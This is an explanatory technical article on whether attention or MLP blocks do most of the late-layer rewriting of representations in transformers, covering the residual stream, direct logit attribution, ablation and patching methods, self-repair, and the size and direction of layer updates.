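# Whether MLP blocks or attention outputs do most of the late-layer rewriting of representations in transformers

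## How attention and MLP blocks change a representation

A transformer is a neural network that turns its input into a sequence of vectors and revises them in a stack of layers. In a language model, each vector belongs to a token (a word or piece of a word); in a vision model, it belongs to a small patch of the image. Every layer changes each vector twice. An attention block adds a vector gathered from across the sequence, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network or FFN) adds a vector computed from one position alone. By the last layer, the result must be in a form that a single linear map can turn into the next token or an image label. Researchers have not agreed on which block does most of the changing in the late layers. "Late" usually means roughly the last quarter of the network, such as layers 61 to 80 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, though studies set the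 boundary in different places.

### The residual stream and its two updates

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up before any layer runs, and each block then adds its output to it. The stream itself does no computation, so whatever a block adds stays there unless a later block adds something that cancels it.

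Most current models are "pre-norm", which means that they normalise the input of each block and leave the stream itself alone. If h is the stream on entry to a layer, the layer computes the following, in notation close to that of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*:

a = Attn(Norm(h))

m = MLP(Norm(h + a))

next h = h + a + m

Here a is the attention output and m is the MLP output. Norm brings a vector to a standard size. Layer normalisation does this by subtracting the mean of the coordinates, dividing by their standard deviation and applying a learned gain and shift. Many recent models use RMSNorm, a simpler version that skips the subtraction. With either version, a block responds to the direction of the stream and hardly at all to its length. The length still matters because an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short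 one, and in a pre-norm model nothing limits how long the stream becomes. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, contrast pre-norm models with older "post-norm" models such as BERT, which bound the stream's length by normalising it after every addition.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. For a given position, a head compares a query vector from that position with a key vector from each position it may draw on, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the vectors at those positions, each multiplied by its weight and by two learned matrices. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, the output of one head at position i is

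Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

where αᵢⱼ is the weight on position j and xⱼ is the vector there. The attention output a is the sum over heads. In models that generate text, j runs over the current position and the earlier ones; in BERT and in most vision transformers it runs over all of them. With the weights held fixed, the whole expression is linear. A head selects, mixes and re-projects what other positions contain, and its nonlinearity lies in the choice of weights. It also works through a narrow channel, often 64 or 128 dimensions by the count of Elhage and colleagues, while the stream of a large model has thousands.

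The MLP applies the same function to each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. If a prompt names a country in its first sentence, the MLP at the last token can use that name only after an attention block has moved it there, possibly forty layers earlier. A late MLP's output can therefore depend on the entire prompt even though its input is a single vector. In the usual sequential layer, that vector already includes the attention output a from the same layer. This dependence on attention is one reason it is hard to separate the two blocks' contributions.

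### The expansion state inside the MLP

Let x stand for the normalised input, Norm(h + a). A standard MLP computes

m = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

The matrix W₁ maps x into a wider space, σ applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately (ReLU, for example, sets negative values to zero), and W₂ maps the result back to the width of the stream. The wide vector σ(W₁ x) is the expansion state. Elhage and colleagues say it is typically four times as wide as the stream, so a stream of 4,096 numbers would expand to 16,384.

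Most large language models now use a gated MLP instead:

m = W₂ (σ(W₁ x) ⊙ W₃ x)

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and the expansion state is now the product in the brackets. Shazeer tested several such gates in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). In one of them, SwiGLU, σ is a smooth function that multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). A gated MLP has three matrices instead of the standard two, so Shazeer cut the width to two thirds to keep the parameter count equal. This would reduce an MLP width of four times the stream's width to about 2.7 times. Some later models use wider gated MLPs, and *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026) gives 3.5 to 4 times as the usual range.

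In both designs, the expansion state is the last thing the block computes before applying W₂. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, where they label it "Act", so that they can compare standard and gated models. W₂ is linear, so m is a weighted sum of its columns, with the coordinates of the expansion state as weights. W₂ also maps a wide space into a narrower one, so some differences between expansion states must disappear, and the expansion state can contain more information than the MLP adds to the stream.

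### Models that depart from the equations

Some models run the two blocks side by side. Both then start from the same state, and the layer becomes

next h = h + Attn(Norm(h)) + MLP(Norm(h))

Some models run attention and MLP blocks in parallel for speed. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an open language model of that name, cites a 15% throughput gain from an earlier codebase, with comparable loss curves early in training. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) mentions two other models with the parallel design, the language model PaLM and the vision model ViT-22B. The design affects the division of labour because an MLP in a parallel layer cannot use what attention fetches in that layer, which only becomes available to the MLP in the next layer. There is also no state to inspect between the two updates. Vigneaux and colleagues, who examined the residual stream after every change to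 it, got two states per layer from GPT-2 but only one from GPT-J, an open model with parallel blocks.

A more serious departure is recent. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open Chinese models, replaces the single stream with several streams. If the rows of X are the streams and F is an attention or MLP block, the update is

next X = B X + C F(A X)

where A combines the streams into one input for the block, C distributes the block's output over them, and B mixes the streams with each other. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another large model with a modified form of the same scheme. An earlier block's output now reaches the end of the network only after every later B has mixed it again. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, observe that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly; they had to train their own 781-million-parameter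 model of this kind because no open one existed. DeepSeek-V4 also uses mixture-of-experts layers as its feed-forward blocks. Such a layer holds many small MLPs, of which some serve every token and a router selects others for each token, and the "MLP output" is their combined result. Evidence from ordinary transformers may or may not hold for these newer designs.

### From the last layer to an output

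After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and applies a linear map. In a language model, this map has one row per vocabulary item and produces a score, or logit, for each possible next token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The prediction comes from the stream at the last position of the prompt. Many vision transformers have an extra position, the class token, which a classifier uses as the image representation. Others average over all patches. The AIMv2 models have no class token, so Odonnat and colleagues averaged over patches in every vision model they tested to keep the procedure uniform. When the readout uses only the class token, whatever the last MLP adds at the patch positions cannot affect the output.

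Since each block only adds to the stream, one can write out the whole network as a sum. For a model with 80 layers,

h₈₀ = h₀ + (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₈₀) + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₈₀)

with h₀ as the embedding. The final representation consists of 161 vectors, 80 of them from attention and 80 from MLPs. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use this decomposition to split the logit of a token among the blocks: the logit is the dot product of h₈₀ with that token's row of the output matrix, and a dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products.

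The final normalisation slightly complicates splitting the logit into shares, because it divides by a number that depends on all 161 terms together. The usual remedy, which *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes, is to fix that number at its value in the actual run. The shares then add up approximately to the logit.

A block's share is its direct effect, the part of its contribution that reaches the readout without passing through any later block. Researchers measure it by projecting the block's output onto the direction that separates two candidate outputs, which is called direct logit attribution. They prefer a difference between two candidates to a single logit because the softmax ignores any constant added to all logits. The direct effect can differ a great deal from the total effect, which is the whole change in the output when one alters a block and recomputes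 everything after it. They can differ because each attention output and MLP output in the sum is a function of the terms before it.

### What counts as rewriting

In one sense, a block rewrites a representation when it moves the vector a long way. Csordás and colleagues measure this by dividing the length of each update by the length of the stream it joins, and they also take the angle between the two. These measures are geometric and need no task or label, but they can mislead. If an MLP output equaled the stream it was added to, the stream would double in length. That is a very large update by the first measure, but the next Norm would undo it completely.

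Rewriting can also mean changing what can be read from the vector. For example, a linear classifier may be able to recover each of two yes-or-no properties of a sentence from the stream, but be unable to recover whether exactly one of them holds until a nonlinear step computes the answer and gives it its own direction. This can happen even though the two properties determine the answer. The standard tool for testing whether a property is readable is the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on a frozen internal state. Odonnat and colleagues trained more than 144,000 of them, at eight points inside each layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it gives no evidence that the model uses it. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate stream to show what the model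 would predict if it skipped all later layers. In some models it fails to give plausible predictions.

The remaining sense is a change in the model's output, which researchers measure by intervening on a block. In an ablation, they replace the block's output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), let the later blocks recompute, and record how the prediction changes. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on a different input. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which moving a single MLP output from one prompt to another flips the predicted word from "Italy" to "France". Both methods normally measure a block's total effect, which includes its influence on later blocks. A small update can have a large effect if two candidate words are nearly tied and the update lies along the direction between them. Studies that measure change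 differently can therefore reach different conclusions about which block matters more in the same layer without contradicting each other.

### Why it matters which block does the work

Whether MLP blocks or attention outputs do most of the late rewriting determines where people who interpret models should look. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) start from a case in which Qwen-2.5-72B gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83. All the products and sums were correct, but at one position the model had written a minus where it needed a plus. The researchers set out to find the part of the network that wrote the wrong sign. The remedy would depend on whether late attention had fetched the sign from earlier text or a late MLP had produced it at that position.

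A behaviour can be easy to locate in a model but hard to change there. In the same study, subtracting one direction from the stream reversed 13 of 14 held-out sign errors of one type in Llama 3.3 70B but almost none in Microsoft's Phi-4, even though the sign decision was just as easy to locate in Phi-4. The likely reason is redundancy, since about 15 layers of Phi-4 wrote the sign together. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem with editing weights. A block that looks decisive while the model runs may only be collecting or amplifying a signal from earlier in the model, in which case its parameters are the wrong ones to edit. To test for this, they copy the weights of single heads or MLP units from a specialised model into its base model and check whether an internal state associated with the specialised behaviour comes back.

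The question matters in practice for pruning, the removal of parts of a trained model to save memory and compute, because the two blocks use different resources. The MLP matrices hold most of the parameters, as *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* points out, whereas attention becomes the main computational burden at extreme context lengths, which is why *DeepSeek-V4* redesigns it. *FFN Fusion* (2025) works with models that have lost the attention blocks in some layers but kept the MLPs, and merges consecutive MLPs so that they can execute together. How much of a model can be removed without harm depends on the test. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and others in which removing half of a model's layers did little damage to its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but hurt its performance in mathematics.

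## Why different measurements credit different blocks

Direct logit attribution measures only what a block's output adds directly to the logits, while ablation and patching also measure how later blocks respond to that output. A late MLP can therefore get credit for the whole prediction under one method and share the credit equally with attention under another, even on the same prompt.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

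McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took three definitions from the theory of causal inference and applied them to language models. Let z be a block's normal output on some prompt and z′ the vector that replaces it. Let m(z) stand for everything the later blocks write when the block outputs z, and let Y(z, m) be the quantity of interest at the output, such as the difference between two logits. With the sign chosen so that a helpful block scores above zero, the definitions are

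total effect = Y(z, m(z)) − Y(z′, m(z′))

direct effect = Y(z, m(z)) − Y(z′, m(z))

indirect effect = Y(z, m(z)) − Y(z, m(z′))

A block's total effect is the change that results from replacing its output and letting all later blocks recompute. The direct effect is the change from the same replacement when the later blocks' outputs are held at their values from the normal run. The indirect effect is the change when the block keeps its normal output but the later blocks' outputs are set to what they would have been after the replacement. If the final normalisation is held fixed, the total effect is exactly the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

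McGrath and colleagues show that direct logit attribution gives the direct effect of replacing a block's output with zeros. Ablation estimates the total effect relative to the chosen replacement.

The result of activation patching depends on which run receives the patch. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) distinguishes "noising" from "denoising". Noising inserts a component's output from a corrupted prompt into a run on the original prompt, which shows what the prediction loses without the normal output. Denoising inserts the component's output from the original prompt into a run on the corrupted one, which shows how much of the original prediction that output can restore on its own. The two results can differ whenever a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

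The term "indirect effect" causes some confusion here because much of the patching literature uses it for the part of a prompt change's effect that passes through a head. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), for instance, reports a "causal indirect effect" for each head, measured by inserting the head's average output from well-formed prompts into a scrambled prompt and recording the rise in the probability of the right answer. By the definitions above, this is a total effect, because it includes what the head writes directly to the output.

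### A worked example

Let d be the direction that separates two candidate answers, and let f be a direction at right angles to it that carries some feature of the text. An attention block writes 2 along f and 0 along d. The MLP after it multiplies whatever it finds along f by 1.5 and writes the result along d, so it writes 1.5 × 2 = 3. Nothing else contributes, and the normalisation is fixed. Replacing each output with zeros gives these effects on the logit difference:

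| Block | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| MLP | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Direct logit attribution gives the MLP all the credit, while ablation credits the MLP and attention equally. Both results are correct, because the MLP wrote the vector that the output map used, but it had nothing to write until attention supplied the feature. Removing either block alone lowers the output by 3, so the total effects add up to 6. Removing both also lowers the output by only 3, because once one block is gone, removing the other changes nothing. Total effects therefore can't be read as percentages of the output.

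The same pattern occurs in real models. A common test is the indirect-object task, in which a model must continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, nine heads help detect the repeated name, and four others, called S-inhibition heads, depend on that information. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 36 possible pairs of one head from each group. For every pair, ablating both heads together had a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone, by up to 0.5 logits.

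Now suppose the MLP writes 3 along d on every input, whatever attention does. Direct logit attribution and zero ablation still give it 3, but mean ablation gives it 0 because its average output is identical to the output being replaced. The 3 correctly measures how far the MLP moves the final representation, while the 0 correctly measures how much it uses the prompt to choose between the candidates.

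The result of mean ablation also depends on which inputs are averaged. An MLP might write 3 on every question about capital cities and 0 on all other text. On one of those questions, mean ablation would measure none of the MLP's contribution if the average came from questions about capitals, and nearly all of it if the average came from ordinary text.

### Self-repair

In the first example, the later block passes on what the earlier one wrote. Later blocks can also counteract an earlier block, or write more when its output is missing. The indirect effect is then negative, so the total effect is smaller than the direct effect. Researchers call the difference self-repair.

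McGrath and colleagues tested a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP block with its output on a different prompt (resample ablation). They repeated this with 15 alternative prompts and compared the direct effects of all later blocks before and after. For most prompts and layers, ablation gave smaller effects than direct attribution. They had expected larger ones, because removing a block should also disrupt the blocks that depend on it.

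Later blocks made up for the loss in two ways. In the researchers' examples, after they removed one attention block, the attention block in layer 20 wrote more strongly in favour of the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Several late MLPs, which lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention provided more of the response to early ablations, but when the researchers ablated attention in layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs lowering the logit less.

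*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains how erasure produces apparent self-repair. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.7x in response. The first component has a direct effect of x, but ablating it also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The 0.7x difference counts as self-repair even though no other component took over the first one's work.

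They measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits but removing it lowers the right token's logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3 logits. They split this amount into changes in the direct effects of later heads, changes in the direct effects of later MLPs, and a remainder they attributed to the final normalisation.

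The normalisation can produce repair without any response from a later block. Removing a head usually shortens the final stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything that remains becomes larger. Let S and S′ be that number before and after the ablation, and let ΔDE be the change in the head's direct effect. For a head whose output reaches no later block, the logit changes by

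Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If S/S′ is 1.02 and the gap between two tokens is 10 logits, the first term restores 0.2 logits. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens on which a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, had its largest direct effects. S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

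Across many layers and models, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and elsewhere they describe 30% as an upper limit on normalisation's share of self-repair. They give no comparable averages for later MLPs and heads, but they found that a few neurons (single coordinates of the expansion state) in the last MLP could do much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most active of 11,008 neurons offset 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Both the neurons involved and the amount of repair varied from prompt to prompt, and on some tokens the repair exceeded the original direct effect.

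Later work has divided the credit more exactly. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed ten heads of GPT-2 XL that copy the right name in the indirect-object task. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of these, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the copied name and now suppressed it less, and 0.51 came from all other heads and MLPs together. The remaining 0.14 or so, about one seventh of the total, came from normalisation.

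Self-repair was weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removing heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model restored 0.55 logits and ended slightly above its starting point, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. One reason is that suppression subtracted 1.1 logits in the intact small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression to release. The comparison covers only one task and its name-copying heads. If the result holds more widely, early studies of self-repair in small models overstate the problem for current models.

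### Standing opposition or a backup

Repair can come from a component that was already opposing the ablated one, or from one that becomes active only after the ablation. Which of these happens determines whether the total effect credits the ablated component correctly. If a late MLP always cancels 70% of what a head writes, the head's net contribution to the normal prediction is 30%, and the total effect is correct. If a dormant head takes over, the ablated head made the whole contribution in the normal run, and the total effect understates it.

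Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for standing opposition. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to their activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed. A unit here was a neuron or another single direction in a block's weights. The contribution followed a nearly straight line:

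contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the normal run and −1 after a full swap, and γ is the unit's fixed response to it. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and negative for 52 of those. A straight line suggests a fixed coupling that already operates in the intact model, since a backup that switches on at some threshold would produce a bend.

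Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far below the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Rushing and Nanda deleted heads, which usually shortens the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in values from a matched statement, which may not shorten it.

Layers also oppose each other in runs without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. Direct logit attribution can therefore credit a block for a vector that the next layer largely removes. This is less of a concern for late blocks, because the effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers.

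True backups seem to exist as well, at least in GPT-2 small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated its main name-copying heads, the effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31 logits. Another head went from lowering the right answer by 0.36 logits to raising it by 0.24. That reversal could also fit the straight-line account, in which the effect of a unit that opposes a signal crosses zero once the signal is weak enough.

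### How single ablations understate importance

When some components back up others, removing one at a time can make all of them look unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the same task in GPT-2 small. The right name normally leads by 2.57 logits, and removing the three main name-copying heads changes this lead by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations. The main heads score low because the backups compensate for their removal, and the backups score low because they contribute little while the main heads are intact.

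Their remedy is to ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and to rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage exposed no backups, so the result depended on removing the right heads. The method therefore requires researchers to know part of the mechanism already.

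Removing more components can even do less harm. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact, but pushed towards the wrong name once it was ablated. One therefore cannot predict from single-block ablations what will happen when all late attention or all late MLPs are ablated at once.

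The architecture also biases ablation comparisons across depth, because later blocks can compensate for the removal of an earlier one. A middle block has many blocks after it, whereas only the final normalisation follows the last MLP. Ablation therefore tends to make the last few blocks look more important than earlier ones. Within a sequential layer, it can also make the MLP look more important than attention, because the MLP runs after attention and can compensate for the loss of its output, while attention cannot compensate for the loss of the MLP.

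### How zero ablation overstates importance

Later blocks are trained on streams that contain an earlier block's usual output. If that output is never close to zero, setting it to zero gives the later blocks an input unlike any in training, and they may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can still disturb later components that are relevant. In its experiments, a smaller model cut out of the original had to keep more components to perform well when zero ablation was used.

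In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) measured how large this error can be. They distinguish "deletion", the loss of information about the input, from "spoofing", in which the replacement inserts misleading or inconsistent information. Replacing an output with zeros, its mean or its value on a random other input deletes the same information in each case, since none of these replacements depends on the current input. If one replacement does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore searched for the constant vector that did the least damage and used it as a baseline.

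On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, replacing the median head or MLP with this best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. For a typical component, almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation therefore came from the replacement itself. Most of these components matter little to the task, so the proportion may be lower for the important ones. Zero ablation's ranking of components had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from carefully matched replacement prompts, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for the best constant. Like mean ablation, the best constant gives no credit to an MLP that writes the same vector on every input.

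Ahmad and colleagues show how zero ablation can add a false signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. Setting it to 4 removes the difference between them, but setting it to 0 moves it far below the value for the false statement. On the true statement, zero ablation therefore replaces evidence for "true" with strong evidence for "false". Mean ablation lands near the midpoint on average, but it can still be far off for statements whose two activations are close together.

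Zero ablation can also understate a head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda sometimes saw the right token's logit rise after they zeroed a last-layer head that had been supporting it. Removing the head's output shortened the residual stream vector, so the normalisation scaled up everything that remained. They recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation.

Some researchers now check how far their interventions move a model from its normal states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares patched and normal residual streams in Google's Gemma 3. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.99 and the length changed by no more than 10%, within ordinary variation. Patching one token position restored 24% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position restored none, although it moved the stream about as far from normal. This control is more convincing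 than a small displacement alone, because a small change in a sensitive direction can have a large effect.

How a study measures damage also matters, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in a discussion of ablation in vision models. If ablating one block lowers the logit difference between two candidate answers from 5 to 4, the probability of the initially preferred answer falls from 99.3% to 98.2%. If ablating another block lowers the difference from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability falls from 62% to 38%. The logit difference falls by one in both cases, but a study that reports probabilities or accuracy would find the second block far more important.

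### Patching in two directions

Patching inserts an output the model produced instead of zeros, but the rest of the run still comes from another prompt. In GPT-2 small, the largest disagreement between denoising and noising that Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe concerns one of the main name-copying heads. Inserting its normal output into the corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any other head. Inserting its corrupted output into the normal run (noising) lowered the difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest effect. The corrupted prompt contained different names, so little else in that run supported the right answer. In the normal run, other heads could make up for the loss.

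Denoising has the opposite weakness and can underrate heads whose effect depends on other heads. The heads that detect a repeated name scored close to zero when the researchers restored them one at a time, because the heads that use their output lacked the other inputs they needed. Noising ranked all nine among the top 26.

Noising and denoising agree more when the prompts are similar. Their rank correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, but with unrelated names it fell to 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Nearly identical prompts don't fully solve the problem, because a patch reveals only what differs between them. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, it still contained a repeated name, and several heads that detect repetition dropped out of the top 26.

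Patching and ablation can give completely different results when several components carry the same signal. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any one of these components is enough to change the answer, but removing any one of them has no decisive effect. This could also happen when many layers write a decision together, as with the choice of sign in Phi-4.

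### The measures and their biases

| Measure | Question answered | Known bias |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | How much does the block's own output add to the final logits? | Misses what later blocks compute from the output; gives credit for vectors that later blocks cancel |
| Zero ablation | What changes if the block writes nothing? | Too high if later blocks receive unusual inputs; too low if there is self-repair |
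| Mean ablation | What changes if the block writes its average output? | Gives no credit for constant contributions; depends on the inputs averaged; too low if there is self-repair |
| Resample ablation | What changes if the block writes its output for another input? | Noisy; can insert misleading information; too low if there is self-repair |
| Patching a corrupted output into a normal run | Does the prediction need the block's normal output? | Too low if other blocks can compensate |
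| Patching a normal output into a corrupted run | Can the block's output restore the prediction by itself? | Too low for blocks that need others to be active; can give full credit to each of several redundant blocks |

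## How large the late updates are and which way they point

Ablation and patching measure a model by disturbing it. Researchers can also leave the model undisturbed and compare the vectors that its attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream. The comparison shows how far each block moves the stream and in which direction, but not whether the move affects the output.

### Relative size and cosine

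The relative size of an update, as Csordás and colleagues measure it, is ‖a‖/‖h‖ for attention and ‖m‖/‖h + a‖ for the MLP, where ‖ ‖ stands for length. The cosine of its angle to the stream is, for attention,

cos(a, h) = a·h / (‖a‖ ‖h‖)

A positive cosine means the update strengthens what the stream already contains, a cosine near zero means it adds something new, and a negative cosine means it erases existing content.

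Suppose the stream is h = (10, 0), attention adds (1, 0) and the MLP then adds (0, 2).

| Block | Relative size | Cosine | Angle by which the stream turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1/10 = 0.10 | 1 | 0° |
| MLP | 2/11 = 0.18 | 0 | 10.3° |

Both updates are sizeable, but only the MLP changes the stream's direction. The next normalisation removes the length that attention added. Attention still slightly reduces the turn, because without the added length, the MLP's update would have turned the stream (10, 0) by 11.3°.

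In general, an update of relative size r at an angle φ to the stream turns it by θ, where

tan θ = r sin φ / (1 + r cos φ)

An update whose length is r times the stream's, with r < 1, can turn the stream by at most arcsin r, which is about 6° for r = 0.1 and 30° for r = 0.5. The cosine between the update and the stream determines how close the turn comes to that limit.

*Process then Retrieve* (2026), a study of vision-language models, compares the two blocks more directly by measuring attention's share of their summed output lengths, ‖a‖/(‖a‖ + ‖m‖). It averages this share separately over image and text tokens. In the example, the share is one third, even though attention doesn't change the representation's direction at all.

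The cosine has weaknesses too, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. A stream probably holds many features in overlapping directions, so alignment with the whole vector is weak evidence about any one of them. An update can also strengthen an old feature while writing a new one. Adding (1, 1) to (10, 0) gives a cosine of 0.71, which looks like strengthening even though half of the update is new.

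### The drop halfway through the network

The size of an update relative to the residual stream should fall with depth even if late layers behave no differently from early ones. Each block normalises its input, so before training all updates have the same expected length, while the stream keeps growing. If the 160 updates of an 80-layer model all had length 1 and pointed in unrelated directions, the stream would have length √k after k updates. The relative size of an update would then be about 0.11 halfway through and 0.08 at the end. Training could offset this by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most models use weight decay, which penalises large weights.

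Csordás and colleagues found a much more abrupt change in Llama 3.1 70B. The relative size of the updates was fairly constant in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Gradual growth of the residual stream can't explain such a sudden drop, so the model must have learned it. The drop was steepest for attention, so the MLP's share of the updates grew in the second half. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B showed a similar drop.

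The cosine changed at the same depth. It was near zero in the first layer, positive for the next few, mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and positive from about the middle onwards. Typical updates in the second half are thus short and point partly along the stream, so they turn it even less than their length suggests.

These measurements come from ten problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Later studies found similar results on other text and in other models, with some exceptions. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) measured whole-layer updates on a relational reasoning task in the GPT-2, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. In most of the pretrained models, updates were nearly at right angles to the stream in the middle layers, then became smaller and more aligned with it in later layers. The first few and the final layers contributed far more than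 the layers between them. Problems with more reasoning steps produced slightly larger updates in some middle and later layers when averaged over all tokens, but not at the final token, where one would expect the model to do most of the work on the answer.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues also used ten GSM8K questions in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026). In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine was clearly negative in the middle layers and increasingly positive afterwards. The Qwen 3 models had weaker alignment in the middle layers and moderately positive values in the late ones. In Gemma 3 12B, the cosine fluctuated from layer to layer, so a smooth shift from erasing to strengthening is common but not universal.

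In the same study, the researchers trained linear probes on each layer's update to recognise patterns such as ABBA. They trained the probes on one set of words ("cat dog dog cat") and tested them on another ("oil pig pig oil"). The probes transferred best in the middle layers, so late updates evidently carry less of this abstract information. This fits the idea that late updates mostly reinforce what is already there.

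Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the MLP and attention blocks. They recorded the length of each layer's update at every step of generation and calculated how well the lengths in pairs of layers jointly predicted their own next values. With MLP updates alone, this "composition" score rose gradually towards the later middle layers, and adding the attention updates made the peak sharper. The score can't show which block changes the direction of the residual stream more, because it uses only lengths and there is no matching layer profile for attention alone.

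The Qwen 3 models differ from Llama most in the size of their updates. Csordás and colleagues found that the relative size of updates fell less in the later layers of Qwen 3 than in those of Llama, especially in the 14B model. The 32B model used all its layers, and its early layers mattered less than its late ones. The mid-depth drop therefore isn't a necessary result of the pre-norm design.

### Small updates that still change the prediction

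To find out what the shorter updates do, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed, relative to its normal length. They recorded the largest change across all tokens and prompts so that they would catch even rare dependences. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on the layers after it, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping a layer in the first half, even though the later layers make smaller updates to the stream.

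In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. The result implies that attention at later tokens makes little use of what most second-half layers write at earlier ones.

A third experiment supports the same conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced the stream at one token with an average, uninformative stream, starting at different layers. If later attention still used information from that token, the answer should change. On an arithmetic prompt, every input token mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly mattered afterwards. The result was less clear for a question that required two factual steps, but replacements in the second half again had little effect. Each result comes from a single prompt, so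 they illustrate the pattern more than they establish it.

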